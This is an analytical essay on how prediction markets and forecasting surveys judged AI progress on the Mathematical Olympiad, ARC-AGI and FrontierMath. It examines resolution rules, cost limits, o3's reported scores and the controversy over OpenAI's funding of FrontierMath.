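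Two Metaculus questions, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) and *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), did not close on the July news and were still open in October 2025. The first also required the AI to take the most recent olympiad, which rules out an old paper it could have practised on. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private wager that copied the first question's terms but dropped the open-source condition. Because a closed model could win the bet, the July scores were good enough for the wager but not for the Metaculus question.

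### The prizes behind the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts

The formal terms of Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* were narrower than its rules summary. According to the summary, the contract would pay Yes if an AI had won the gold medal before 1 January 2026, with the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets verifying the outcome. Under the formal terms, Kalshi's *IMOAI*, it would pay Yes only if someone had won the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Grand Prize by the deadline.

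The IMO Grand Challenge is a set of proposed rules for an AI olympiad contestant. The AI receives each problem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and must return a proof that Lean can check within ten minutes. The AI's makers must publish it as open-source software before the first day of the contest. The challenge's page calls the rules preliminary.

The challenge had also been dormant for some time. Rute (2024), in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, explained on the challenge's forum that the computer scientist Daniel Selsam had written the rules and formed a committee, but that the effort "never went anywhere". In the same discussion, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on that committee, called it an inactive idea and said Selsam had lost interest after deciding that proofs in ordinary language were the way forward. The discussion took place in November 2024, so for most of 2025 real-money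 traders were betting on the verdict of a committee that had already stopped working.

XTX Markets, a trading firm, created the $10 million AIMO Prize fund in 2023 to encourage open development of AI for mathematics. The Oxford Mathematical Institute describes the $5 million grand prize as an award for the first publicly shared model capable of winning an olympiad gold medal. Smaller prizes reward progress on problems with numerical answers. Rute said in 2024 that AlphaProof couldn't win the grand prize because Google DeepMind hadn't made it open source.

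The companies' July results met neither set of conditions. On 21 July Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, told the Grand Challenge forum that Google DeepMind's model didn't seem to qualify because it was proprietary. Another member added that it hadn't used Lean. One participant suggested relaxing the rules, since the olympiad's graders had verified the solutions by other means. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards. Buzzard wrote that the intent had "absolutely" been to require proof-checking software and open-source methods.

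In 2021, Yudkowsky noticed the open-source requirement and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging the prediction true even if the technical ability existed. He and Christiano dropped it from their bet, but Kalshi and Polymarket brought it back by naming the challenge as a source.

Under Kalshi's formal terms, a company's gold score could not trigger a payout, and the contract was to settle as No unless someone won one of the two prizes by the end of December. A trader who had read only the summary could reasonably have expected Yes in July.

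Polymarket's 2025 contract left slightly more room for argument. It would resolve Yes "if any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by 31 December. The terms listed the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as resolution sources, with a Yes resolution if either showed that an AI had won. Someone holding Yes could argue that winning a gold medal was the real condition and that the prizes were only one way to meet it. But the olympiad hadn't awarded a medal to any AI, and neither source had a winner to report.

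Traders relied on the named sources. The contract attracted about $1 million in volume from 929 traders. In its last recorded trades, people bought No at 99.9 cents, and one trader sold 264 Yes shares for a total of 26 cents. These prices leave little doubt that Polymarket settled the contract as No, five months after two companies reported gold scores. They also suggest that nobody had won either prize by then, which matters for Kalshi's contract too.

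Another Polymarket contract, *Nothing ever happens AI edition*, listed "AI wins IMO gold medal" as a future event. It opened on 19 September 2025 and would pay Yes if neither that nor any of four other events happened before the end of the year. DeepSeek's openly available model reached its gold score within that period, but Yes was still trading at 99.9 cents when the contract ended.

Polymarket then used the same sources for a 2026 contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, which opened in November 2025, and the result was similar. In the months before the 2026 olympiad, traders paid between 57 and 82 cents for Yes. In July 2026 AI systems scored 42 out of 42, more than a gold medal required. By August the price of Yes had fallen to between 15 and 22 cents, and the contract was still open.

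A forecast of AI ability would have risen on that news. A machine-written commentary on the contract's page attributes the low price to the olympiad's rules, which admit only secondary-school students. A simpler explanation, based on the resolution sources, is that neither prize had a declared winner. The earlier high prices may have come from people who had read only the title or who expected an open-source winner. Total volume was only about $10,000, so a few traders could have moved the price in either direction.

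These rules also explain part of the gap between Manifold and real-money markets before the 2025 contest. One trader commented on Manifold's 2025-only market that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money contracts were about an open-source AI. The 30% forecast scores worse than a 50% forecast would if the question is whether a company reached a gold score, but it scores fairly well against a No settlement. Some of the real-money traders were probably betting on the contract's title rather than its rules, so neither score measures exactly what they believed about AI.

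Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* let traders bet more explicitly on the prize itself. It required XTX Markets to announce a winner before 2026.

### The cost limit on ARC-AGI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran the Manifold market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, on when a system would reach that score on ARC-AGI's public puzzles. It offered several dates, the earliest being 1 January 2025. A result would count from the day someone reported it, even if they submitted it to the leaderboard much later. Greenblatt also said he would apply a limit roughly in line with the leaderboard's $10,000 cap on computing costs, but was unsure how to apply it to private models with no known price.

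o3 passed 85% twelve days before the first deadline, and that date still resolved No. Only its expensive run on the public puzzles had got there, and the cheaper one fell about nine puzzles short. A trader who had bought Yes on the announcement regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

Metaculus asked in which year an AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI and resolved the question as of 20 December 2024, the day of the announcement, so it must have accepted one of the expensive runs. The same announcement therefore counted as a success on Metaculus and a failure on Manifold. Greenblatt's condition is useful to anyone who wants to know when such ability becomes affordable, but a No on his market doesn't mean that forecasters who expected 85% in 2024 were wrong about what AI could do.

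### Repeated attempts and rival scores on FrontierMath

The FrontierMath forecasts were about the best score at the end of 2025, so settling them depended on what counted as a score. Manifold's FrontierMath market copied its rules from the AI Digest survey and used AI Digest as its source. Tools and scaffolding were allowed if they gave the AI no systematic unfair advantage over humans. Computing could cost no more than paying a person to do the same task to the same standard. For a problem that would take a specialist ten hours at $100 an hour, the limit was $1,000.

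The rules excluded pass@k, in which a system produces k answers and an automatic grader gives credit if any of them is right. This can raise scores considerably. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Traders on the market discussed an Epoch AI analysis from autumn 2025 that counted every problem solved in at least one of many runs by different models. By that count, 57% of the problems had been solved, while the best score when the survey's questions resolved was 40.7%.

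A system could still make many attempts if it chose among them without seeing the correct answer. It might compare its drafts, look for mistakes and submit the answer it rated most likely to be right. On Manifold's 2025-only olympiad market, one trader made a similar distinction, arguing that a system writing in Lean could try a billion proofs because Lean checks whether a proof is valid but doesn't show how to find one. The trader argued that a system writing proofs in ordinary language would effectively get one try, since nobody would grade ten versions.

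The fiercest dispute was over whose test result should count. OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini, using Python and its own scaffolding, which was more than double what Epoch AI found in its own test. An earlier Manifold market with lower score brackets had already settled on "above 30%" because of OpenAI's number. One trader thought this absurd, and compared it to taking an exam with unlimited time, discarding the worst attempts and reporting the result. The trader argued that companies had every incentive to inflate their scores, and that a number obtained under different conditions couldn't be compared with anyone else's.

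The trader on the other side was about 95% sure the score was genuine. OpenAI had probably let the model make many attempts and compare them, which took far more computing but didn't involve looking at the answers. The rules covered AI systems, and on this view a model with better software around it is a better system.

Both traders had a point, since the score could be honest and still not be comparable with Epoch AI's. The rules allowed scaffolding, which favored the second trader, but they left the final decision to AI Digest, which had not publicly confirmed that it would accept the 32%. The dispute did not affect the early settlement, because 40.7% is also above 30%. In the later market, 40.7% falls in the 40–45% bracket.

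The table lists each recorded settlement. For the other contracts, it lists the last known status or the result the rules required.

| Question | Deciding clause | Settlement or status |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: AI gold on any olympiad by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges it | Yes |
| Manifold: cash-prize twin of the same market | Same as above | Annulled, 9 December 2024 |
| Manifold: AI gold at the 2025 olympiad | Reported by 20 August 2025, within human time limits | July 2025 scores met the terms |
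| Manifold: gold by an AI publicly accessible before the 2025 olympiad | Some outsiders could run the model before the contest | No, 29 July 2025 |
| Manifold: gold by a model published before the 2025 olympiad | Model available, or described in detail in a paper, before the contest | At 5% after the July scores |
| Manifold: gold by a publicly available language model before 2026 | Release after the contest allowed if the model had not trained on the problems | At 91% in December 2025 |
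| Metaculus: date of gold by an open-source AI | Open source, on the most recent olympiad | Open in October 2025 |
| Metaculus: date of gold by a publicly available language model | Available to the public | Open in October 2025 |
| Kalshi: AI wins olympiad gold before 2026 | Someone wins the IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO Grand Prize | Rules called for No |
| Polymarket: AI wins olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Same two prizes as sources | Last trades at 99.9 cents for No |
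| Polymarket: AI wins olympiad gold in 2026 | Same two prizes as sources | Open in August 2026, Yes at 15–22% |
| Manifold: 85% on ARC-AGI's public puzzles by 1 January 2025 | Computing cost of roughly $10,000 or less | No |
| Metaculus: year an AI reaches 85% on ARC-AGI | o3's expensive run counted | Resolved as of 20 December 2024 |
| Manifold: best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | AI Digest's figure, no pass@k | 40.7%, in the 40–45% bracket |

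## ARC-AGI forecasts before o3

In June 2024, when the ARC Prize contest opened, the best score on ARC-AGI's private puzzles was 33%. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, had scored 20%. At that pace, roughly three points a year, no system would reach 85% until about 2040.

The record then rose much faster. ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score was 55.5% when the contest closed on 10 November. Extending the trend from those five months in a straight line gives 85% by about the end of May 2025. Both trends were defensible, and forecasters' median dates fall between the dates the two trends imply.

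### What forecasters could see in autumn 2024

ARC Prize ran two leaderboards with very different budgets. Contest entries had to attempt 100 private puzzles in under 12 hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, using about $10 of computing. The public leaderboard let people call commercial models over the internet and spend up to $10,000. The top scores were still surprisingly close in September 2024, when ARC Prize put the leading contest entry at 46% and the leading public one at 43%. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the public record was 53.6% on 18 December, two days before o3 was announced.

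The systems near the top used language models but were built specifically for these puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt's entry, which held the public record in September, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that worked on the examples. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, used test-time training, which adjusts the model on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

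Models that were only given the puzzle in a prompt did far worse. GPT-4o scored 5%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, 18%. Forecasters therefore had only one public ARC-AGI result from a reasoning model, and it was only four points higher than an ordinary model's. This makes it partly understandable that they did not expect o3's result three months later.

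The people who ran the test didn't expect it either. When it announced the contest's winners in early December, ARC Prize (2024) called the fact that the test was still unbeaten "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". But Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They also expected every leading AI system to adopt some form of program search within one to two years.

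### Metaculus's dates for the first 85%

Four people answered Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois* (2024), which opened on 24 July 2024. Their combined median was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 27 June 2025 to 5 March 2028. Metaculus resolved the question as of 20 December 2024, about eighteen months before the median and six months before the start of that range.

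The actual date therefore fell in the earliest quarter of the distribution. If the forecasters had spread their first 25% of probability evenly between the question's opening and 27 June 2025, the date would have been at about the 11th percentile. If they had put most of that 25% on 2025, as people who knew the scores might well have, the percentile would be lower.

Even at face value, this is weak evidence. If forecasts are well calibrated, one result in four should fall in the earliest quarter of the forecast distribution. There were also only four forecasters. Had they been picked at random from a large group, there would have been a one-in-sixteen chance that all four expected a later date than the group's median forecaster, and a five-in-sixteen chance that at least three did. They weren't a random sample either, since they had chosen to answer an obscure question. At most, the forecasts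 show that a few interested people expected to wait a year or two longer than they did.

A larger group, of twelve people, gave earlier dates in answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), which opened on 1 October. Their median was 7 August 2025, and the middle half ran from 18 February 2025 to 5 March 2026. o3 arrived before this range too, but only about two months before it began and less than eight months before the median.

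That comparison has a serious limitation. The figures come from a copy of the page saved in February 2025, when the question was still open, so some of the twelve forecasters may have made or updated their forecasts after the o3 announcement. Anyone who did so and gave a date in 2025 must have thought that o3's result wouldn't count. If all the forecasts were made before the announcement, the earlier median makes sense, because by October people had watched the record rise for months.

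### Manifold's prices on the Grand Prize

Far more people traded on whether someone would claim the $600,000 Grand Prize. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% with 202 traders in a copy saved on 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI announced o3. A Yes resolution required a score of 85% on the private puzzles, and one trader reminded the others that the prize didn't allow closed models.

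The price was also an indirect forecast of AI ability. Meeting the prize's conditions meant scoring 85% with an open system on about $10 of computing. Traders gave that a 49% chance, so they should have given at least as high a chance to some system, open or closed, reaching 85% at any cost. They were clearly more optimistic about AI than the four Metaculus forecasters, who gave this easier event only about a 37% chance by the end of 2025, based on linear interpolation between their lower quartile and median.

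One trader, asked why AI should reach 85% when the record was around 30%, answered "Vibes based for the most part", adding that the puzzles seemed easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions, and beating the test had become prestigious. Another bought Yes at 54% after reading a paper that reported a score of 61.9% on the public puzzles using test-time training. This was a better reason, although scores on public puzzles are less reliable than scores on private ones because developers can tune their systems to the public puzzles.

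An undated copy of Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, apparently from autumn 2024, lists prices from several related markets. Traders gave the prize a 4% chance of being claimed in 2024 and a 57% chance by the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, one market stood at 68% and another at 78%, while the prices on the page's own market, which had only 22 traders, added up to 58%. Since these prices for nearly the same event differed by as much as 20 points, a ten-point gap between Manifold and another site means little.

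Traders were also doubtful about ordinary models. Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* stood at 28% with 54 traders, after Greenblatt had reported 50% on the public puzzles using GPT-4o. The 28% is a poor measure of what people thought GPT-4o could do, because much of the doubt was about the market's rules. One trader argued that Greenblatt's script had solved the puzzles and GPT-4o had only helped. Others replied that the script was useless without the model. The market's creator agreed with them but was waiting for the public leaderboard, where Greenblatt's score was 42%.

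### The Good Judgment Open crowd and the missing winner

Forecasters overestimated the result in the one question with a fixed date. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) opened on 14 June 2024, and 45 people had made 370 forecasts when it closed on 11 November. The final crowd forecast gave a 94% probability to a winning score from 55% up to 70%, and a 2% probability to a score from 40% up to 55%. The ARChitects, a team that also used test-time training, won with 53.5%.

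This was a terrible probability forecast. It gave the actual outcome a 2% chance, which corresponds to 5.6 bits of surprise. Its Brier score, summed over the question's five ranges, was 1.85, where the worst possible score is 2.

The crowd almost certainly chose the wrong range because of the prize's eligibility rules. MindsAI led the contest with 55.5%, half a point inside the crowd's range, but only teams that published their code could win, and MindsAI chose not to. First place went to the ARChitects, whose score fell in the next range down. Good Judgment Open's question text gave the contest's name, the state of the art and the deadline, but not the open-source requirement. A forecaster who read only that text and checked the leaderboard would have been very confident in the wrong answer.

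The other possible source of the 55–70% range is ARC Prize's public leaderboard, where the top two entries scored 58.5% and 62.8% on the public puzzles. A forecaster might have confused the two leaderboards. This is less likely, since ARC Prize verified those entries only around the end of the contest, and the MindsAI score explains the forecast without any confusion.

The crowd could have forecast better without knowing more about AI. First place paid $25,000, which isn't much to a team that might build a business on its method. A forecaster who saw that the runner-up was below 55% and gave MindsAI a one in five chance of keeping its code private would have put about 20% on the lower range, cutting the surprise from 5.6 bits to 2.3.

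The question provides almost no evidence of excessive optimism about AI, because the best score in the contest was above 55%. The 94% forecast doesn't show foresight either, since by 11 November the crowd only had to look up a number. The June forecasts, made when the record was about 34%, would be better evidence of what people expected of AI.

### What o3 scored and what it cost

OpenAI had ARC Prize run o3 at two settings, a cheap one with 6 attempts at each puzzle and an expensive one with 1,024. At the cheap setting, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, 22 points above the previous public record.

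Estimates of o3's dollar costs depend on the assumed price per token, because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. ARC Prize first reported $6,677 for the cheap run on the 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which was about ten times as high. In December 2025 it switched to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The table shows the number of tokens in each run multiplied by each price.

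| Run | Score | Tokens | At $60 per million | At $600 per million | At $80 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, cheap | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,700 |
| Public, cheap | 82.8% | 111 million | $6,700 | $67,000 | $8,900 |
| Semi-private, expensive | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $340,000 | $3.4 million | $460,000 |
| Public, expensive | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $570,000 | $5.7 million | $760,000 |

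At the first and last prices, both cheap runs were within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. At the March 2025 price, the 75.7% run cost twice the limit. Nearly everyone repeated the claim that o3 reached 75.7% within the rules, but that claim depends on a price OpenAI had not yet set. The expensive runs were far over the limit at all of these prices. By the latest figures, o3 used about $4,560 of computing per semi-private puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

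The evidence that o3's true accuracy is above 85% is also slightly weaker than it looks. On 100 puzzles, a score of 87.5% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so o3 could easily have scored 84% on a different 100 puzzles of equal difficulty. Its score of 91.5% on 400 public puzzles makes a fluke much less likely, though those puzzles had been online for years.

OpenAI legitimately trained this o3 on about 300 of the public training puzzles, which ARC Prize had published so that systems could learn the basic ideas the test assumes, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The leading contest teams also trained on ARC-like puzzles, and MindsAI had even used the harder public evaluation set. But GPT-4o, which scored 5%, had no reported training of this kind, so the rise from 5% to 75.7% overstates how much reasoning had improved OpenAI's models in general. ARC Prize had not tested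 an o3 without the ARC training and couldn't say how much that training had helped.

### Which forecasts o3 contradicted

Both Metaculus medians were too late, by about a year and a half for the group of four and by under eight months for the group of twelve. They underestimated progress, but by much less than forecasts did in 2022, when one year's progress on MATH matched what forecasters had expected in four years.

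Spending may explain part of the error. Neither date question's title mentions a budget, and Metaculus resolved the first one on an expensive run. A forecaster could have judged AI's abilities correctly and still not guessed that OpenAI would use several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing on 100 coloured-grid puzzles. Spending can't explain the whole error, though, because the cheaper run's 22-point gain was about as large as the contest's total gain over five months.

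Nobody claimed the Grand Prize in 2024, so the traders who had put the chance at 4% were right to think it unlikely. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, o3 couldn't take the fully private test because it ran on OpenAI's servers and the contest allowed no internet access.

The 49% for the end of 2025 now looks too high, if anything. ARC Prize reported in its review of the 2025 contest that the Grand Prize was still unclaimed. The price may have been sensible when traders set it, because the contest later moved to a harder set of puzzles, which left teams with little reason to chase 85% on the old ones. Later copies show the same Manifold market at 32%, then 12%. A trader who bought Yes on 16 December as a bet on rapid AI progress would have lost most of the stake even though that progress came.

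In Greenblatt's market on Manifold, traders who bet that AI would not reach 85% on ARC-AGI in 2024 won because of the market's cost clause. Affordable AI fell narrowly short of 85%.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the December version. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said the released model could handle images, had been tuned for chat and other products, had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI, and couldn't use as much computing per answer. On the semi-private puzzles it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At medium it left seven puzzles unanswered, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%. At the high setting it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard.

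The drop matters for forecasts of what customers would be able to use. At the medium setting, the released o3 was the strongest publicly available model ARC Prize had tested, and it scored about the same as the best public entry from before o3. A question about when a model on sale would first score 85% would still have been open in April 2025. The drop doesn't show that the December scores were false, since ARC Prize had run those tests itself. It also can't be used to measure how much the ARC training had contributed, because OpenAI changed the model and cut its computing at the same time.

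## FrontierMath forecasts before o3

Forecasters had watched language models struggle with ARC-AGI for years, but they had only six weeks to consider FrontierMath before OpenAI announced o3. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark for Epoch AI on 8 November, and the o3 announcement followed on 20 December. Epoch AI had published only one round of test results by then, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate.

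### Manifold's prices on a score above 85%

The probability of Yes in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* fell from 31% on 30 November to 29% on 16 December, four days before the o3 announcement. The number of traders rose only from 48 to 49 between those dates, so people with advance knowledge of the announcement, if there were any, don't seem to have bet in this market.

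Traders gave a 29% chance that some model would solve almost all the problems within about two years, which was a bold forecast when the best models scored 2%. o3's score of 25% was far below the threshold and left the question open, so the surprise over o3 doesn't show that the price was too low.

One trader may have been holding the price up in November with an offer to spend 25,000 mana on Yes at 30%, in a market where only about 14,000 mana had changed hands. While that offer stood, other traders couldn't push the price below 30% without first betting No against the whole offer. By 16 December the price was slightly lower, so the trader had probably withdrawn the offer.

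This market was a copy of the researcher Matthew Barnett's Manifold market, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, which allowed an extra year. Any model that passed 85% before 2027 would also meet Barnett's deadline, so the probability on his market should have been at least 29% just before o3, and may have been much higher. It was 81% in February 2025, but by then traders had known about o3 for two months. Metaculus forecasters also knew about o3 when they gave a median of 65.7% that month for the best score in 2025.

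The day after the o3 announcement, Barnett confirmed that a model could use any amount of computing, but traders were still betting partly on the quality of the test. One noted that about 5% of the problems were thought to contain errors, so a model would need to solve about 90% of the sound ones. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of all problems, including the hardest tier, which Epoch AI had added in 2025. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three original tiers and removed five. Some of those errors may not have affected the stored answer, but if 45 or more of the stored answers were wrong, even a model that solved every problem correctly couldn't have scored above 85%.

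In a smaller Manifold market, *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, traders bet on what kind of system would lead at the end of 2025. On 30 November 2024, the prices were 45% for Google DeepMind, 43% for OpenAI and 34% for developers from outside Britain and America. These add up to 122%, although only one of the three could hold the record. The market had five traders, too few for its prices to count as much of a forecast.

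### Who answered the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey is much better evidence, because it asked people directly for the best FrontierMath score by 31 December 2025, and a good number of them answered before o3. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recall a debate at the time over whether AI progress was about to hit a wall. They promoted the survey on Twitter, through AI Digest's mailing list and among people they knew. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers.

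Of the 421 respondents, 353 answered the FrontierMath question. Epoch AI found that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Few groups were more inclined to expect rapid progress, so general scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain any underprediction.

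The survey was open for 20 days before the o3 announcement and 31 days after it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that helped run the survey, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 138 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

### The two medians

Epoch AI puts the early group's median "around 30% below" the final result of 40.7% and the later group's about 10% above it.

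This could mean percentage points or a percentage of 40.7. In percentage points, the first median was roughly 10% and the second roughly 50%. As percentages of 40.7, they would be about 28% and 45%. It must mean percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues list o3 at 24% and report that it had already exceeded the pre-o3 median, which therefore couldn't have been 28%.

The early group therefore expected the best score to rise from 2% to about 10% by the end of 2025. The result was about 30 points higher, four times their median. The Hypermind crowd had made a similar error on MATH in 2022, when it also expected real progress from a very low score, but far less than occurred.

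The organisers' description of the test probably contributed. They told respondents that the problems typically took experts hours or days, and that three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had found them exceptionally hard. One of the three, Terence Tao, thought that solving them in the near term would basically take either a real expert in the area or someone like a graduate student, perhaps working with AI and algebra software.

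These descriptions fit the harder problems better than the easier ones. Epoch AI has since classified about a quarter of the problems as undergraduate level, half as graduate level and a quarter as research level, so a model could score about 25% by solving only undergraduate-level problems. The survey's description also called the problems "guessproof", meaning that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. But a model can sometimes find the right answer through an informal argument, without proving it. Respondents who assumed a model would have to work as Tao described had good reason to forecast a low score.

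Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, answered the survey on 13 December, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimating it on FrontierMath.

Manifold's staff don't seem to have expected high scores either. Their first market on the survey's FrontierMath question put all scores from 30% to 100% into one bracket and split lower scores into several. Traders eventually gave the top bracket an 89% chance. Manifold then opened a replacement with more useful brackets, and said it would do the same for any market where AI exceeded expectations.

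### Why the pooled median came so close

The median of all the FrontierMath answers was 40%, less than a percentage point from the result. Neither group had a median near 40%, so the close match doesn't show that the crowd forecast well.

Suppose a third of the answers to this question came before o3 and two thirds after, as in the rest of the survey, and nearly everyone in the first group forecast less than 40%. The pooled median would then be about 40% if only about a quarter of the second group also forecast less than 40%. That median would be near the top of the first group's forecasts and in the lower part of the second group's.

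The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was about 10% among responses up to 19 December and about 50% among those from 21 December onward. The reported 40% depended on how many people answered in each period, so it is little evidence that anyone foresaw the result and no evidence that the crowd did so before o3.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 132 valid ranges for FrontierMath, 76.5% contained it. That is close to 80%, but combining the early and later groups could hide poor calibration within them here too. If half of the early group's ranges and 90% of the later group's had contained the result, the total would have been about 77%.

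Answering after o3 was announced seems to have helped people on the survey as a whole. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth overall and eighth among those who answered after the announcement, so only two of the top ten, including Cotra in third place, had answered before it. Another member of the project came 41st overall and eighth in the early group, so eight of the top 41 had answered early. If timing had made no difference, about 14 of them would have.

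The survey's question about RE-Bench is a better sign of foresight because most respondents were forecasting from the same starting score. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a strong reference solution scores 1, and o3 raised the starting score only from 0.60 to 0.61. The pooled median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. However, the result covered only five of the seven problems, and respondents who answered after o3 were somewhat more optimistic on this question too.

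### What o3 scored

OpenAI's chart, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, showed o3 at 25.2% and the previous best at 2.0%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company got the 25.2% score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a great deal of computing on each problem. The chart also had a darker bar at about 8%, which was probably o3's score with a single attempt at each problem.

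OpenAI hadn't said what its o3 run cost, so the survey's organisers had to estimate what o3 would have scored if it could spend no more than it would cost to pay people for the same work. They did this by finding the score at which o3 and a human would cost the same, a method described in the comments on Manifold.

An initial guess put o3's cost at $20 a problem for a score of 8% and $10,000 a problem for 25%. The guesses for people were $200 and $1,000 for the same scores. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of cost, o3 and people cost the same at a score of about 16%. A revision lowered the estimates for o3 to $7 and $1,200, which moved that point to about 24%.

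That is where the survey's 24% came from, and it is close to OpenAI's 25.2% only because of the second set of guesses about cost. One Manifold trader had guessed that o3's score would count as only 5–10% under the same rules.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

A month after the o3 announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was in "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and most of the people who had forecast scores on it or written problems for it hadn't known.

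According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, so nobody had yet tested o3 on problems with answers OpenAI couldn't access.

Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or could see the solutions. The contract hadn't stopped Epoch AI from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically. The Decoder, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, says more than 60 mathematicians had worked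 on the problems without knowing.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the problems. A commenter told Epoch AI to get that in writing, and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

Access to the answers isn't evidence that OpenAI used them. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by checking which of several methods scores best, so even a written promise not to train on it would have left some doubt. OpenAI denied both uses, though outsiders had no way to check.

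The secrecy about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath also put forecasters at a disadvantage. Someone who knew in November that OpenAI had paid for the test might have guessed that the company cared about doing well on it. That would have been a reason to expect a higher score, or at least that OpenAI would take the lead.

### Whether Epoch AI's lower score rescues the early forecasts

After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test, and the model scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. OpenAI's December run had probably also used more computing. Epoch AI later reported that o3's highest score in its own tests was 18.7%.

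| Score for o3 | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 8% | OpenAI, December 2024 | Lower bar on the chart, probably one attempt per problem |
| 25.2% | OpenAI, December 2024 | Heavy use of computing |
| About 24% | AI Digest's estimate | Score at the cost of human work |
| About 10% | Epoch AI, April 2025 | The released model |
| 18.7% | Epoch AI, later figure | Highest of Epoch AI's scores for o3 |

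The same disagreement affected Manifold's market *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* The market was supposed to use OpenAI's figure for the released model, but OpenAI didn't publish one. The market's creator thought Epoch AI's scores were too far below OpenAI's to compare directly, and in May resolved the market to "less than 30%", which was consistent with both organizations' scores.

Epoch AI's 10% score for o3 weakens the claim that o3 passed the early group's forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over. By that measure, o3 only matched the group's median forecast, though AI had still made all the progress by April 2025 that the group expected by December. If 18.7% is the fairer figure, o3 had clearly passed the median.

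The early group's error on the question it answered does not depend on o3's score. AI Digest settled that question with Epoch AI's own measurement of 40.7%, about 30 points above the group's median. Epoch AI also produced the 2% figure that the group started from.

People who answered after o3 made a more understandable error, because they started from a score based on OpenAI's testing, while the result came from Epoch AI's testing. If the survey had listed o3 at 18.7% instead of 24%, some of them would presumably have given lower forecasts, and their median might have been closer to 40.7%.

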